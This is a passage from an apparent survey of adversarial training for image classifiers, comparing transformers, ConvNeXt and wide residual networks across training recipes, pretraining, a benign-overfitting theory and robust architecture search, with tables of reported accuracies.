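| ConvNeXt-T | Collapsed | 44.4 | 79.9 | 77.7 |
| PoolFormer-M12 | 34.1 | 34.7 | 76.8 | 75.7 |

Heavy augmentation helped every network in ordinary training but hurt every one in adversarial training. ConvNeXt has no attention, so the harm cannot come from attention alone. PoolFormer's training collapsed at the recipe's weight decay of 0.5, so it kept the usual 0.05.

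### Why strong augmentation harms

In ordinary training, a large network fits its images easily, and augmentation makes memorizing them harder. Adversarial training already demands more capacity, and Debenedetti and colleagues argue that heavily distorted images use up still more of it without a matching gain on new images. This is consistent with the underfitting that Xie and Yuille saw in deep networks on ImageNet. It is harder to reconcile with the benefit of larger weight decay, which also regularizes. The proposed explanation is a guess that weight decay replaces some of the regularization lost by reducing augmentation.

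A second explanation concerns the training attack. Debenedetti and colleagues measured how close an attack of k steps comes to a 200-step attack:

d = (loss after k steps − loss after 200 steps) / loss after 200 steps

The relative difference d compares the loss after a one-step attack with the loss after a 200-step attack. If the two attacks raise the loss to 1.8 and 2.0, d is −0.1. With the light recipe, the one-step attack came closer to the 200-step attack on XCiT-S12 than on ResNet-50. With heavy augmentation and low weight decay, the one-step attack on XCiT-S12 fell far short of the 200-step attack. The network had therefore trained on weak adversarial examples, and AutoAttack found stronger ones.

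Some of the 13-point gain may therefore come from the one-step attack rather than from augmentation itself. Training the largest XCiT with two steps instead of one raised its robust accuracy from 43.8% to 47.6%, which is consistent with this. The augmentation ablation used one step throughout.

Mo and colleagues trained with ten steps and got a different result. On CIFAR-10, MixUp and CutMix slightly improved the robust accuracy of ViT-B, from 48.3% to 49.1%, but clean accuracy fell from 85.5% to 83.2%. RandAugment still reduced robustness. Their network also started from pretrained weights and was trained on only 50,000 images, so it was more likely to overfit than a network trained on ImageNet from scratch. Mild augmentation could plausibly help the first network and harm the second for that reason.

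### Pretraining

Pretraining matters most on small datasets. When Mo and colleagues adversarially trained ViT-B from random weights on CIFAR-10, it reached only about 30% accuracy under attack even on its training images. The model was underfitting, whereas convolutional networks are known for robust overfitting. Starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet with ordinary training raised AutoAttack accuracy by about 16 points on average. Pretraining on 14 million images instead of 1.2 million gave no further gain. Doubling the 40 epochs of adversarial training also didn't help and, if anything, lowered robustness.

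Debenedetti and colleagues pretrained adversarially instead, on ImageNet at 8/255, and then fine-tuned for 20 epochs with TRADES. On CIFAR-10, XCiT-S12 compared as follows:

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, 300 epochs | 82.8 | 39.5 |
| From scratch, with generated images | 80.0 | 47.9 |
| Adversarial pretraining on ImageNet | 90.1 | 56.1 |

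Generated images closed about half of the gap, so a shortage of data explains much of the failure from scratch. (The ViT-B/2 that reached over 71% had 50 million generated images and a different optimizer; the next section returns to it.)

The light recipe also gave better starting weights for fine-tuning than the heavy one. After fine-tuning, its lead in robust accuracy was 1.8 points on CIFAR-10, 1.2 on CIFAR-100, 2.9 on Caltech-101 (photographs of objects) and 5.5 on Oxford Flowers, much smaller than its 13-point lead on ImageNet. In these experiments the heavy recipe also used the ε warm-up, because pretraining at 8/255 failed without it.

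### Gradient clipping and the optimizer

Gradient clipping scales down the weight gradient whenever its length exceeds a limit, which Mo and colleagues set to 1. This keeps the direction of the update the same and prevents a single batch from moving the weights too far. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 with and without clipping.

| Network | Without clipping (%) | With clipping (%) |
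|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 10.0 | 48.3 |
| DeiT-S | 10.0 | 47.3 |
| Swin-B | 44.9 | 45.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 49.0 | 49.2 |

Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows and works in stages like a convolutional network, could be adversarially trained without gradient clipping. Some recipes for ordinary transformer training omit clipping, so a developer who copies one may see adversarial training fail immediately and blame the architecture.

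Mo and colleagues also conclude that SGD is necessary, but their results do not establish this. ViT-B reached 49.1% with SGD and a learning rate that drops in steps, against 46.2% with AdamW and a rate that rises and then falls. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the same comparison gave 67.0% and 66.8%. Mo and colleagues tested each optimizer with only one learning rate and one weight decay, and Debenedetti and colleagues got their results with AdamW. The comparison does show that training is sensitive to the optimizer and learning rate schedule, since AdamW with a stepped learning rate left Swin-B at 10% on both datasets.

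### Weakening the attack early in training

Mo and colleagues proposed two ways to make the first epochs easier. Both change how the training attack computes its perturbation and fade out as training proceeds.

Attention Random Dropping (ARD) acts on the backward pass. An attention layer A takes an input z and passes on z′ = z + A(z), so the gradient of the loss reaches z along two routes, one through A and one through the shortcut. ARD multiplies the first route by a random switch u:

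∂L/∂z = ∂L/∂z′ · (u · ∂A/∂z + 1)

Each attention layer has its own switch u, which is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. When u is 0, the attack gets no information about how that layer would respond, but the forward pass does not change.

At every attack step, Perturbation Random Masking (PRM) picks a fraction k of the image patches at random and resets their perturbation to zero before computing the next gradient.

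The probability p of dropping each attention gradient and the fraction k of patches left unperturbed both fall linearly from 1 to 0 over the warm-up epochs. With a ten-epoch warm-up, the attack at epoch 4 drops each attention gradient with probability 0.6 and leaves 60% of the patches unperturbed. After the warm-up, the attack is ordinary PGD.

| Dataset and network | Neither (%) | ARD (%) | PRM (%) | Both (%) |
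|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B | 49.1 | 49.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| CIFAR-10, Swin-B | 46.9 | 44.4 | 47.3 | 47.5 |
| CIFAR-10, DeiT-Ti | 43.6 | 45.5 | 45.7 | 46.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ConViT-B | 34.2 | 49.2 | 49.3 | 49.3 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B | 28.8 | – | – | 34.6 |
| ImageNet, Swin-B | 37.9 | – | – | 38.6 |

ConViT-B, a transformer with a soft bias towards local attention, gained the most AutoAttack accuracy, but its plain run had largely failed, with a clean accuracy of only 61.5%. For networks whose plain run had trained properly, the two methods together added between 0.6 and 2.4 points of AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10. Mo and colleagues searched over four warm-up lengths for every network and method and reported no repeated runs, so the smaller of these gains are weak evidence that the methods help.

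They did not compare the two methods with a plain ε warm-up, a simpler method that also weakens the attack early in training. The large gain for ViT-B on ImageNet came from runs of only ten epochs. DeiT-S, a smaller network of the same design, reached 37.9% without either method in the 110-epoch runs of Debenedetti and colleagues.

### A theory of benign overfitting

In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) prove that a simplified transformer under adversarial attack can fit its training data almost perfectly and still do well on new data, which is called benign overfitting.

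In their data, an image is a sequence of M patches, each a vector of d numbers. One patch holds the signal, which is one of two perpendicular vectors of length ‖μ‖ depending on the class. The other patches are Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The model is

f(X) = (1/M) · Σₗ softmax(xₗᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ) X W_V w

where xₗ is patch l and X holds all the patches. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Training adjusts the three matrices, while the output vector w stays fixed. The attacker may move every patch by an ℓ2 distance of up to τ.

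The outcome depends on τ, on the number of training images N and on the signal-to-noise ratio, SNR = ‖μ‖/(σ√d). In the table, d_h is the width of W_Q and W_K, and κ is the target training loss.

| Size of τ | What happens to attention | Condition for benign overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| At most of order ‖μ‖/log d_h | It learns to favour the signal patch | N · SNR² at least of order 1 |
| Above that, up to order ‖μ‖ | Its weights stay near 1/M, so the model is effectively linear | N · SNR² at least of order 1/κ, and about M times as many iterations |
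| ‖μ‖ or more | Irrelevant | None: every classifier has a robust error of at least 25% |

With a small τ, attention and the matrix W_V reinforce each other. More weight on the signal patch aligns W_V with the signal, which in turn strengthens the gradient that directs attention there. A moderate τ cancels these updates. In the first two regimes the robust test error is at most

exp(−C · d · SNR² · (1 − τ/‖μ‖)²)

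for some constant C. An attack half as strong as the signal therefore cuts the exponent to a quarter of its value without an attack. Once τ reaches ‖μ‖, the attacker can erase the signal patch, and images of the two classes look alike.

The theory loosely parallels the augmentation results. Zhang and colleagues note that adding noisy copies of images raises the number of training images (N) but lowers the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). Because the theory depends on N × SNR², using four times as many images at half the SNR gives no benefit.

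The theorem omits a real transformer's activation functions, normalization and shortcuts. It assumes two classes with no wrong labels, an attacker who always finds the worst perturbation, and a τ that stays fixed during training, so it doesn't cover warm-ups. It also needs d to be much larger than N², but for CIFAR-10, N² is 2.5 billion, and a 16×16 colour patch has 768 values. The synthetic experiments matched the predicted boundary, but they used at most 22 training samples and an attack with 5% of the signal's strength. Zhang and colleagues report similar patterns on real images and with ViT-Base, after rescaling the images and adding noise to fit the theory. Their advice to choose a small τ is of limited use to a developer, because the threat usually determines the budget.

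### Several methods degrade on ViT-B/16

More recent work still reports poor results for transformers. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (Wei, Zhang et al., 2026) proposes two training attacks. One maximizes the sum of cross-entropy and the KL divergence from the clean prediction, and the other takes a single step in the direction that changes the predicted probabilities fastest. Both did well on convolutional networks. On ViT-B/16 with CIFAR-10, clean and robust accuracy dropped significantly for the new methods and all four older ones in the comparison, including TRADES.

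Wei and colleagues blame the architecture, arguing that a transformer without built-in assumptions about images underfits a small dataset and that global attention makes its gradients too noisy for an attack to follow. As evidence for the noise, they measured how much the average length of the input gradient varies from batch to batch, relative to its mean. This relative variation was 0.345 for ViT-B/16, 0.268 for DenseNet-121 and 0.247 for ResNet-18.

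The training recipe is a more likely cause. The paper reports training every network for 100 epochs with a learning rate of 0.0003 and batches of 32 images. It mentions no pretraining, gradient clipping, ε warm-up or adjusted weight decay, and its explanation refers to training from scratch. The patch size may also have hurt robustness. Patches of 16×16 pixels divide a 32×32 image into only four, and the paper does not mention enlarging the images or shrinking the patches. Mo and colleagues used 4×4 patches, which give 64 per image, along with ImageNet weights and gradient clipping, and their ViT-B was about as robust as a ResNet-50.

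The underfitting that Wei and colleagues describe is real, but pretraining largely fixes it. Their argument about noisy gradients is weaker. Poor training may itself cause erratic gradients, and in the light recipe a single attack step worked better against a transformer (XCiT, which contains some convolutions) than against ResNet-50. Their accuracy figures are also not comparable with the ℓ∞ results above, because they come from AutoAttack under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, even though the networks were trained at 8/255 with steps along the gradient's sign.

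## Convolutional networks and transformers compared

The transformers described in the last section caught up with convolutional networks only after researchers found training recipes that suited them. Early studies reached conflicting conclusions about whether attention itself makes a classifier harder to attack, mostly because the networks they compared also differed in size, training data and recipe.

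### Networks without adversarial training

Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, attacked published ImageNet networks that had received only ordinary training. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack on 1,000 images at two very small perturbation budgets, for pixel values between 0 and 1. MLP-Mixer combines patches with fully connected layers instead of attention.

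| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | ε = 0.001 (%) | ε = 0.003 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, sharpness-aware training | 76.7 | 59.8 | 26.0 |
| ViT-S/16 | 77.6 | 48.1 | 6.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7 | 39.8 | 5.4 |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 73.8 | 34.5 | 3.8 |
| ViT-B/16 on top of ResNet features | 84.0 | 27.7 | 0.9 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7 | 15.9 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 70.0 | 14.3 | 0.4 |
| Swin-S | 81.8 | 7.9 | 0.1 |

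Plain vision transformers resisted attacks best, and adding convolutional layers in front of one raised its clean accuracy but made it easier to attack. Shao and colleagues explain this by the spatial frequencies to which each architecture is sensitive. They computed PGD perturbations at ε = 0.01, split them into slowly varying and rapidly varying parts, and added only one part to the image. With the rapidly varying part alone, ViT-B/16 kept 33.4% accuracy and a ResNet-50 only 3.3%. With the slowly varying part alone, the two were close, at 55.8% and 59.0%. Convolutional networks seem to rely more on fine edges and textures, which a small perturbation can change. Because the perturbations were filtered after the attack had finished, the test provides little evidence about attacks that search for slowly varying perturbations from the start.

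The ranking also does not closely match how much each network uses attention. Swin, which uses attention in every block but only within local windows, was less robust than ResNet-18. Sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when they shift slightly, raised ViT-B/16 by another 20 points, nearly the gap between the plain version and the convolutional networks. The attack budgets are also tiny. A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one step on the 0-to-255 scale, so it would be lost to rounding in an ordinary image file. At ε = 0.01, still below the usual 4/255, no network kept even 1% accuracy.

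Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, used budgets of about 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 16/255 on ImageNet. Two of their six attacks, Carlini–Wagner and the version of PGD that chooses its own step size, reduced the accuracy of every transformer and convolutional network to 0%. This is compatible with Shao and colleagues' result, because transformers have an advantage only at budgets where an undefended network keeps some accuracy under attack.

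One lasting difference between convolutional networks and transformers is that adversarial images made against one usually fail to fool the other. Images made against a pretrained ResNet-50 fooled ViT-L/16 on 11.8% of ImageNet images, and those made against ViT-L/16 fooled the ResNet on 34.3%. Combining the two networks helped against an attacker who cannot see the weights, but an attacker with full access could break the combination by blending the gradients of both networks.

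### Matching size and activation

In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) compared two networks of similar size, DeiT-S (22 million parameters) and ResNet-50 (25 million). After 100 epochs of training on ImageNet, the two had nearly the same clean accuracy. Without adversarial training, the transformer's lead at ε = 0.001 shrank to 22.1% against 17.8%. The team then trained both networks with a one-step attack at 4/255.

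| Network | Activation | Clean accuracy (%) | 100-step PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.8 | 32.3 | 26.4 |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.4 | 40.3 | 35.5 |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.5 | 40.3 | 35.5 |

Replacing the ResNet's ReLU activation with the transformer's GELU eliminated a 9-point gap between the two models under AutoAttack. The gain attributed to attention in comparisons between ReLU and GELU networks therefore came from the activation function.

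Bai and colleagues matched model size, training length and attack, but let each family keep the optimizer and augmentation that worked for it. A single shared recipe would have handicapped one family or the other. Adversarial training of ResNet-50 collapsed with AdamW and became unstable with strong augmentation. The ResNet's recipe, SGD with momentum and no strong augmentation, lowered DeiT-S's clean accuracy by 6.6 points and its accuracy under PGD by 8.4. DeiT-S needed strong augmentation, but with a warm-up that raised its strength over the first ten epochs; without the warm-up, accuracy under a 5-step attack was about 4%.

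DeiT-S still did better than ResNet-50 on unusual images that no attacker had altered. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, DeiT-S reached 12.2% accuracy after ordinary training, compared with 6.3% for the best-tuned ResNet-50. Training a ResNet-50 to imitate DeiT-S did not help (5.2%), while a DeiT-S trained to imitate a ResNet-50 kept most of its lead (10.9%).

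### Attacks in norms not seen in training

Convolutional networks and transformers also differed under attacks in norms they had not been trained against. In *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, Croce and Hein (2022) attacked the adversarially trained networks of Bai and colleagues under three budgets: the usual 4/255 in ℓ∞, 2 in ℓ2, and 75 in ℓ1, which limits the sum of all absolute changes. They also trained three networks themselves for this comparison. The first was a ConvNeXt-T, and the second was a ResNet-50 with GELU, a patch stem and depthwise convolutions, which process every channel separately. The third replicated Bai and colleagues' ResNet-50 with GELU and reached the same 36.7% in ℓ∞, so the table lists only the original. Croce and Hein measured accuracy on 1,000 images with the gradient attacks in AutoAttack.

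| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | ℓ∞ (%) | ℓ2 (%) | ℓ1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 68.2 | 36.7 | 15.6 | 3.1 |
| DeiT-S | 66.4 | 35.6 | 40.1 | 21.7 |
| XCiT-S | 72.8 | 41.7 | 45.3 | 22.2 |
| Modified ResNet-50 | 69.9 | 44.0 | 34.3 | 11.2 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 70.7 | 46.2 | 30.6 | 9.2 |

ResNet-50 and DeiT-S have equal robust accuracy in ℓ∞ but differ by 24 points in ℓ2. Much of the ℓ2 gap is unrelated to attention. In a series of short training runs, Croce and Hein changed ResNet-50 one component at a time. Replacing its stem with a patch stem raised ℓ2 accuracy from 16.7% to 35.4% and lowered ℓ∞ accuracy from 28.1% to 27.4%. Switching only the activation to GELU raised ℓ∞ accuracy to 29.6% and lowered ℓ2 accuracy to 13.6%. The two changes together gave 33.4% in ℓ∞ and 37.6% in ℓ2.

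### ConvNeXt and ViT on ImageNet

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) made the fullest comparison on ImageNet in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*. They trained ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S, which have similar parameter counts and compute, using two attack steps and a perturbation limit of 4/255. They also trained Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, which has equal blocks at one resolution like ViT but uses depthwise convolutions instead of attention.

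Each network came in two versions, one with a patch stem and one with a convolutional stem. The convolutional stem shrinks the image gradually, using convolutions that each halve the resolution and are followed by layer normalization and GELU. ViT needs four of these convolutions to match its 16-pixel patches, and ConvNeXt needs two to match its 4-pixel patches. Replacing the patch stem with a convolutional one adds very few parameters.

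The basic recipe trained networks from random weights for 50 epochs, with random crops as the only augmentation. The full recipe started from a network already given ordinary training on ImageNet, added heavy augmentation and ran for 300 epochs. Accuracy under attack was measured with AutoAttack on 5,000 images.

| Network | Stem | Basic recipe, ℓ∞ (%) | Full recipe, clean (%) | Full, ℓ∞ (%) | Full, ℓ2 (%) | Full, ℓ1 (%) |
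|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | Patch | 37.1 | 72.4 | 48.6 | 38.0 | 14.9 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional | 37.6 | 72.7 | 49.5 | 48.4 | 24.5 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | Patch | 31.7 | 69.0 | 44.2 | 36.6 | 14.9 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | Convolutional | 33.5 | 70.2 | 45.9 | 49.2 | 27.9 |
| ViT-S | Patch | 31.8 | 69.2 | 44.0 | 37.5 | 15.1 |
| ViT-S | Convolutional | 34.4 | 72.5 | 48.1 | 50.4 | 26.7 |

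Whether ConvNeXt or ViT is more robust depends on the training recipe and the norm. With patch stems and the basic recipe, ConvNeXt leads by 5.3 points in ℓ∞ robust accuracy. With convolutional stems and the full recipe, it leads by 1.4 points, and ViT leads by about 2 in both other norms. ViT also led in ℓ∞ after ordinary pretraining but before heavy augmentation and longer training, when ViT-S with the convolutional stem had 44.3% and ConvNeXt-T had 42.2%. Heavy augmentation then raised ConvNeXt by 5.3 points and lowered ViT by 0.3, and the extra 250 epochs raised ConvNeXt by 2.0 and ViT by 4.1.

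Heavy augmentation helped here, although Debenedetti and colleagues had to remove it in their light recipe. The starting weights probably explain the difference, since training ConvNeXt from random weights with heavy augmentation failed in these experiments too.

The isotropic network isolates the effect of attention better than the other two. With patch stems it matches ViT-S in ℓ∞ (44.2% against 44.0%), and with convolutional stems it trails by 2.2 points. Attention thus adds between zero and about two points in this layout, less than the 3.6 to 4.4 points that separate the isotropic network from the staged ConvNeXt. Zhang and colleagues, who proved the theorem on benign overfitting, point out that such comparisons measure differences in performance but do not show what attention does during adversarial training.

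The stem has its largest effect in the norms that training did not cover, where it adds 10 to 13 points under the full recipe. The reason is less clear. A patch stem did much better in ℓ2 than ResNet-50's own convolutional stem, so overlapping convolutions cannot be the whole explanation. ResNet's stem also has max-pooling and only one convolution, and neither set of experiments separates the effects of these factors.

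Singh and colleagues also found that testing the trained network on larger images improves ℓ∞ robustness. This surprised them because, with ε fixed for each pixel, a larger image gives the attacker more pixels to change.

Their larger networks reached 56.3%, and ConvNeXt remained the most robust in ℓ∞ across the range of sizes. Other teams have since trained larger networks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) re-tested a published ConvNeXt-L with 198 million parameters and measured 60.1% accuracy under AutoAttack on 1,000 images. Both ConvNeXt and Swin networks were among the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models on RobustBench in February 2025.

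### CIFAR-10 with generated images

On CIFAR-10, wide residual networks held the top places for robustness for years. Shao and colleagues trained a ViT-B with 4×4 patches for only 20 epochs, starting from ImageNet weights. With TRADES, it reached 49.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 49.3% for WRN-34-10. The transformer's clean accuracy was higher, at 85.0% compared with 81.6%, but that gap may be due more to the pretraining than to the architecture.

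In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) used 50 million images from a diffusion model instead of pretraining. They closely followed the recipe of an earlier WRN-70-16, training with TRADES on a mix of 80% generated and 20% real images. Their main result is 74.97% robust accuracy for ViT-L/2, which has 302 million parameters, against 71.07% for the best wide residual network in their tables. They count 50,000 images as an epoch, so 2,000 epochs are 100 million images and 10,000 epochs are 500 million.

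| Network | Parameters (millions) | Epochs | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 | 267 | 2,000 | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| Ra WRN-70-16 | 267 | 2,000 | 93.27 | 71.07 |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 | 2,000 | 94.35 | 71.31 |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 | 2,000 | 94.75 | 72.17 |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 | 6,000 | 94.92 | 72.52 |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 | 10,000 | 95.76 | 74.97 |

(One of the paper's tables gives 74.94% for the last row.) The headline lead of 3.9 points shrinks to 1.1 when ViT-L/2 trains for as long as the convolutional networks. The other 2.8 points come from training it five times longer.

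A fair comparison for the long ViT-L/2 run is the WRN-94-16 of Bartoldson and colleagues, which also processed 500 million images in training, counting repeats, and reached 73.7%. Wu, Song and colleagues leave it out of their main results table, explaining that the earlier work covered only CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, had not yet released its images, and concentrated on data instead of the model. They compare the two models in the text, where ViT-L/2 leads by 1.3 points with fewer parameters and one-sixth as many distinct images, which were also of slightly lower quality.

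Parameter counts make the large transformer look more efficient than it is. ViT-L/2 trained about 3.3 times more slowly than ViT-B/2 on the same hardware. ViT-B/2 needs 21.9 billion FLOPs per image, so ViT-L/2 probably needs about 70 billion. That is nearly twice as many as WRN-70-16 and, judging by the number of blocks, about a third more than WRN-94-16. ViT-B/2 is stronger evidence for the transformer architecture, since it beat WRN-70-16 by 0.6 points with 56% of the compute. But the WRN-82-8 of Bartoldson and colleagues, trained on better images with the same compute as WRN-70-16, scored 0.3 points higher than ViT-B/2.

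Several of the choices behind these numbers differ between the families:

- **Optimizer.** The transformers trained with Lion, which updates each weight by the sign of an averaged gradient. SGD left ViT-B/2 at 75.1% clean accuracy, and the paper gives no robust accuracy for that run. A switch to Lion improved WRN-28-10 only from 67.3% to 67.4%, so the optimizer does not explain the transformer's lead. Nobody repeated the test on WRN-70-16, and Lion was unstable on the small network until the learning rate was halved.
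- **TRADES weight.** ViT-B/2 did best at β = 3, and the earlier work on wide residual networks had settled on 5. At β = 5 ViT-B/2 reached 70.98%, just below Ra WRN-70-16. Its lead over that network therefore depends on the tuning of β, for which the paper reports test accuracy.
- **Data mix.** The table below gives ViT-B/2's accuracy under 40-step PGD after 1,000 epochs.

| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy (%) | 40-step PGD (%) |
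|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.2 | 56.9 |
| 0.2 | 91.3 | 66.7 |
| 0.5 | 93.3 | 71.3 |
| 0.8 | 94.2 | 73.5 |
| 0.9 | 94.4 | 73.8 |
| 1 | 94.4 | 73.6 |

Trained only on real images, the transformer is well behind, with a robust accuracy of 56.9% that would be lower under AutoAttack, where a WRN-70-16 without extra data has reached 60.1%. When half the images are generated, the transformer is less than 3 points below its result with the best mix, and dropping the real images altogether lowers accuracy by only 0.2 points. The earlier work found 0.8 to be the best share of generated images for wide residual networks, so the best mix differs little between the two families.

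The PGD figures are not directly comparable with AutoAttack figures for other networks. ViT-B/2 had 73.5% accuracy under PGD after 1,000 epochs at the standard mix, but 71.3% under AutoAttack after 2,000 epochs. For Bartoldson and colleagues' wide residual networks, accuracy under the two attacks usually differed by about one percentage point.

On CIFAR-100, ViT-B/2 and WRN-70-16 were practically level after 2,000 epochs, at 42.74% and 42.67%.

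### Fine-tuning on small datasets

Most developers don't have 50 million generated images or the compute to train on them, so they adapt a pretrained network, called a backbone, to their own data. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* covers 40 backbones from 19 architectures, with 5 to 90 million parameters. It combines each backbone with two losses and three ways of fine-tuning on six small datasets, including aircraft, flowers, pets and satellite images, for a total of 1,440 configurations. The training attack was 10-step PGD with adaptive step sizes and a perturbation limit of 4/255. The tests covered clean images, AutoAttack in ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1, and common corruptions such as blur and snow.

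The ranking compares 80 combinations of backbone and loss on 30 pairs of dataset and test. On each pair, a combination scores one point for every other combination it beats, so the maximum is 30 × 79 = 2,370. After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, ConvNeXt-B with TRADES came first with 2,281 points. CoAtNet-2, a hybrid of convolution and attention, came second and third, with 2,127 and 2,116 points for two different kinds of pretraining. ConvNeXt-T took the first three places among networks of 25 to 30 million parameters.

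Among networks with fewer than 10 million parameters, the hybrid CoaT-Tiny ranked first, and it came 18th overall, ahead of many networks several times its size. EdgeNeXt was second in that group. The benchmark's overview lists EdgeNeXt as convolutional but its discussion calls it a hybrid, so the claim that hybrids do best among small networks rests mainly on CoaT.

Part of the convolutional lead comes from the choice of loss, because convolutional and hybrid networks gained most from TRADES, while attention networks did about equally well with either loss. The ranking also depends on the amount of fine-tuning. Adversarially pretrained backbones took the top three places after 5 epochs, and also when only a new final layer was trained on a frozen backbone, but the best of them came ninth after 50 epochs.

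These results appear to contradict those of Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), who trained networks from scratch against ℓ∞ attacks in *Exploring the Relationship between Architecture and Adversarially Robust Generalization*. Convolutional networks were more robust to ℓ∞ attacks, but most transformers were more robust to ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. On CIFAR-10, PVTv2, a transformer with stages, kept 46.1% accuracy under an ℓ1 attack, compared with 15.9% for a ResNet. The pattern was similar when the networks were the same size.

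Pretraining could account for much of the disagreement. Singh and colleagues found that starting from clean pretrained weights raised the ℓ2 accuracy of ConvNeXt-T with a patch stem from 28.9% to 42.4%, and its ℓ1 accuracy from 8.8% to 18.9%. ViT-S lost a little accuracy from the same change, falling from 35.5% to 34.5% in ℓ2 and from 15.1% to 12.6% in ℓ1. The transformer was therefore better in these two unseen norms only without pretraining. The convolutional baseline also differs, since Liu and colleagues' most striking contrast is with a ResNet, which has the stem that did badly in ℓ2. Only the fine-tuning benchmark tuned hyperparameters separately for each network.

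The benchmark is biased against slower backbones, which got less tuning because each configuration had a compute budget instead of a fixed number of trials. It also stops at 90 million parameters, and attention networks may do better above that size.

### Which family leads, by data, size and training length

The table lists ℓ∞ results, except in the last two rows, which rank networks across all tests in the fine-tuning benchmark. Margins are in points of robust accuracy.

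| Training data | Network size (millions of parameters) | Training length | Leader | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, real images only | 85 to 267 | 400 to 1,000 epochs | Wide residual network | Over 3, recipes differ |
| CIFAR-10, transformer pretrained on ImageNet | 46 to 87 | 20 epochs | Neither | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 plus 50 million generated images | 85 to 302 | 2,000 epochs | Transformer | 0.2 to 1.5 |
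| CIFAR-10 plus 50 to 300 million generated images | 302 to 366 | 10,000 epochs | Transformer | 1.3 |
| ImageNet, convolutional stems, random start | 22 to 29 | 50 epochs | ConvNeXt | 3.2 |
| ImageNet, convolutional stems, pretrained start | 22 to 29 | 300 epochs | ConvNeXt | 1.4 |
| Six small datasets, pretrained backbones | 5 to 10 | 50 epochs | Hybrid | Ranking only |
| Six small datasets, pretrained backbones | 25 to 90 | 50 epochs | ConvNeXt | Ranking only |

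Transformers gain more than convolutional networks from extra images and longer training. This puts them ahead on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it only narrowed ConvNeXt's lead. The transformers of up to a billion parameters that reached 71.0% on ImageNet fit the same trend, but their size and web-scale training data also differed, so their result doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. A comparison with a ConvNeXt of the same size trained on the same images is missing.

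## Architecture search for robustness

People designed most of the convolutional networks and transformers that researchers train adversarially. In neural architecture search (NAS), a program chooses the layers and connections. Several teams have used NAS to look for networks that gain more robustness from adversarial training.

The search space is the set of networks the program may choose from. Most methods search for a cell, a small graph of layers, and stack copies of it to build the network. In NAS-Bench-201, a search space used in many studies, a cell has four nodes joined by six edges. Each edge carries a 3×3 convolution, a 1×1 convolution, average pooling, a skip connection (which copies its input) or nothing. This allows 5⁶ = 15,625 cells, but some are equivalent, leaving 6,466 different networks. Huang, Lu and colleagues could try every combination in their grids of depths and widths,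 but most other search spaces are far too large for that.

The search strategy determines which candidates to try. Random search draws them at random, evolutionary search alters the best ones found so far, local search moves from a cell to its best neighbour, and differentiable search uses gradient descent.

Scoring the candidates takes most of the compute. The most faithful score is robust accuracy after full adversarial training. With seven attack steps, each training iteration takes about as much computation as 17 forward passes, compared with 3 in ordinary training. Wu, Liu and colleagues (*Robust NAS Under Adversarial Training*, 2024) adversarially trained all 6,466 networks on three datasets with three random seeds each. This took about 107,000 GPU-hours, although the images were at most 32×32 pixels and each run lasted only 50 epochs. Search methods therefore rely on estimates that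 take less compute.

### Sampling from a supernet

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *When NAS Meets Robustness*, reduced the computation needed for the search by using a supernet, one large network that contains every candidate. Each of the 14 edges in their cell can carry a separable convolution (one filter per channel, then a 1×1 convolution that mixes the channels), a skip connection, both or neither, which gives about 268 million possible cells.

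1. Build the supernet with every operation switched on.
2. For each training batch, switch off a random set of operations, attack the remaining network with 7-step PGD and update its weights.
3. Draw 1,000 cells at random. Each inherits its weights from the supernet.
4. Fine-tune each cell adversarially for three epochs, then measure its accuracy under PGD on validation images.

The fine-tuning matters because the shared weights are a compromise among all the candidates. It raised average accuracy under attack considerably, to 50.3%.

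Guo and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to separate the 300 most robust cells from the 300 least robust, using as inputs the 28 on-off settings that describe a cell. Almost all of the fitted weights were positive, so adding nearly any operation was associated with higher robustness. Density, the share of possible operations that a cell contains, correlated strongly with accuracy under attack, and they concluded that dense connections improve robustness.

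Denser cells also contain more convolutions, however, and accuracy rose steadily with the number of convolutions alone. The correlation therefore does not separate the effect of connections from that of size. Among small and medium cells with similar numbers of convolutions, accuracy was higher when more of the convolutions joined consecutive nodes. Such convolutions form a chain, so this result fits the advantage of depth that Huang, Lu and colleagues found at equal compute.

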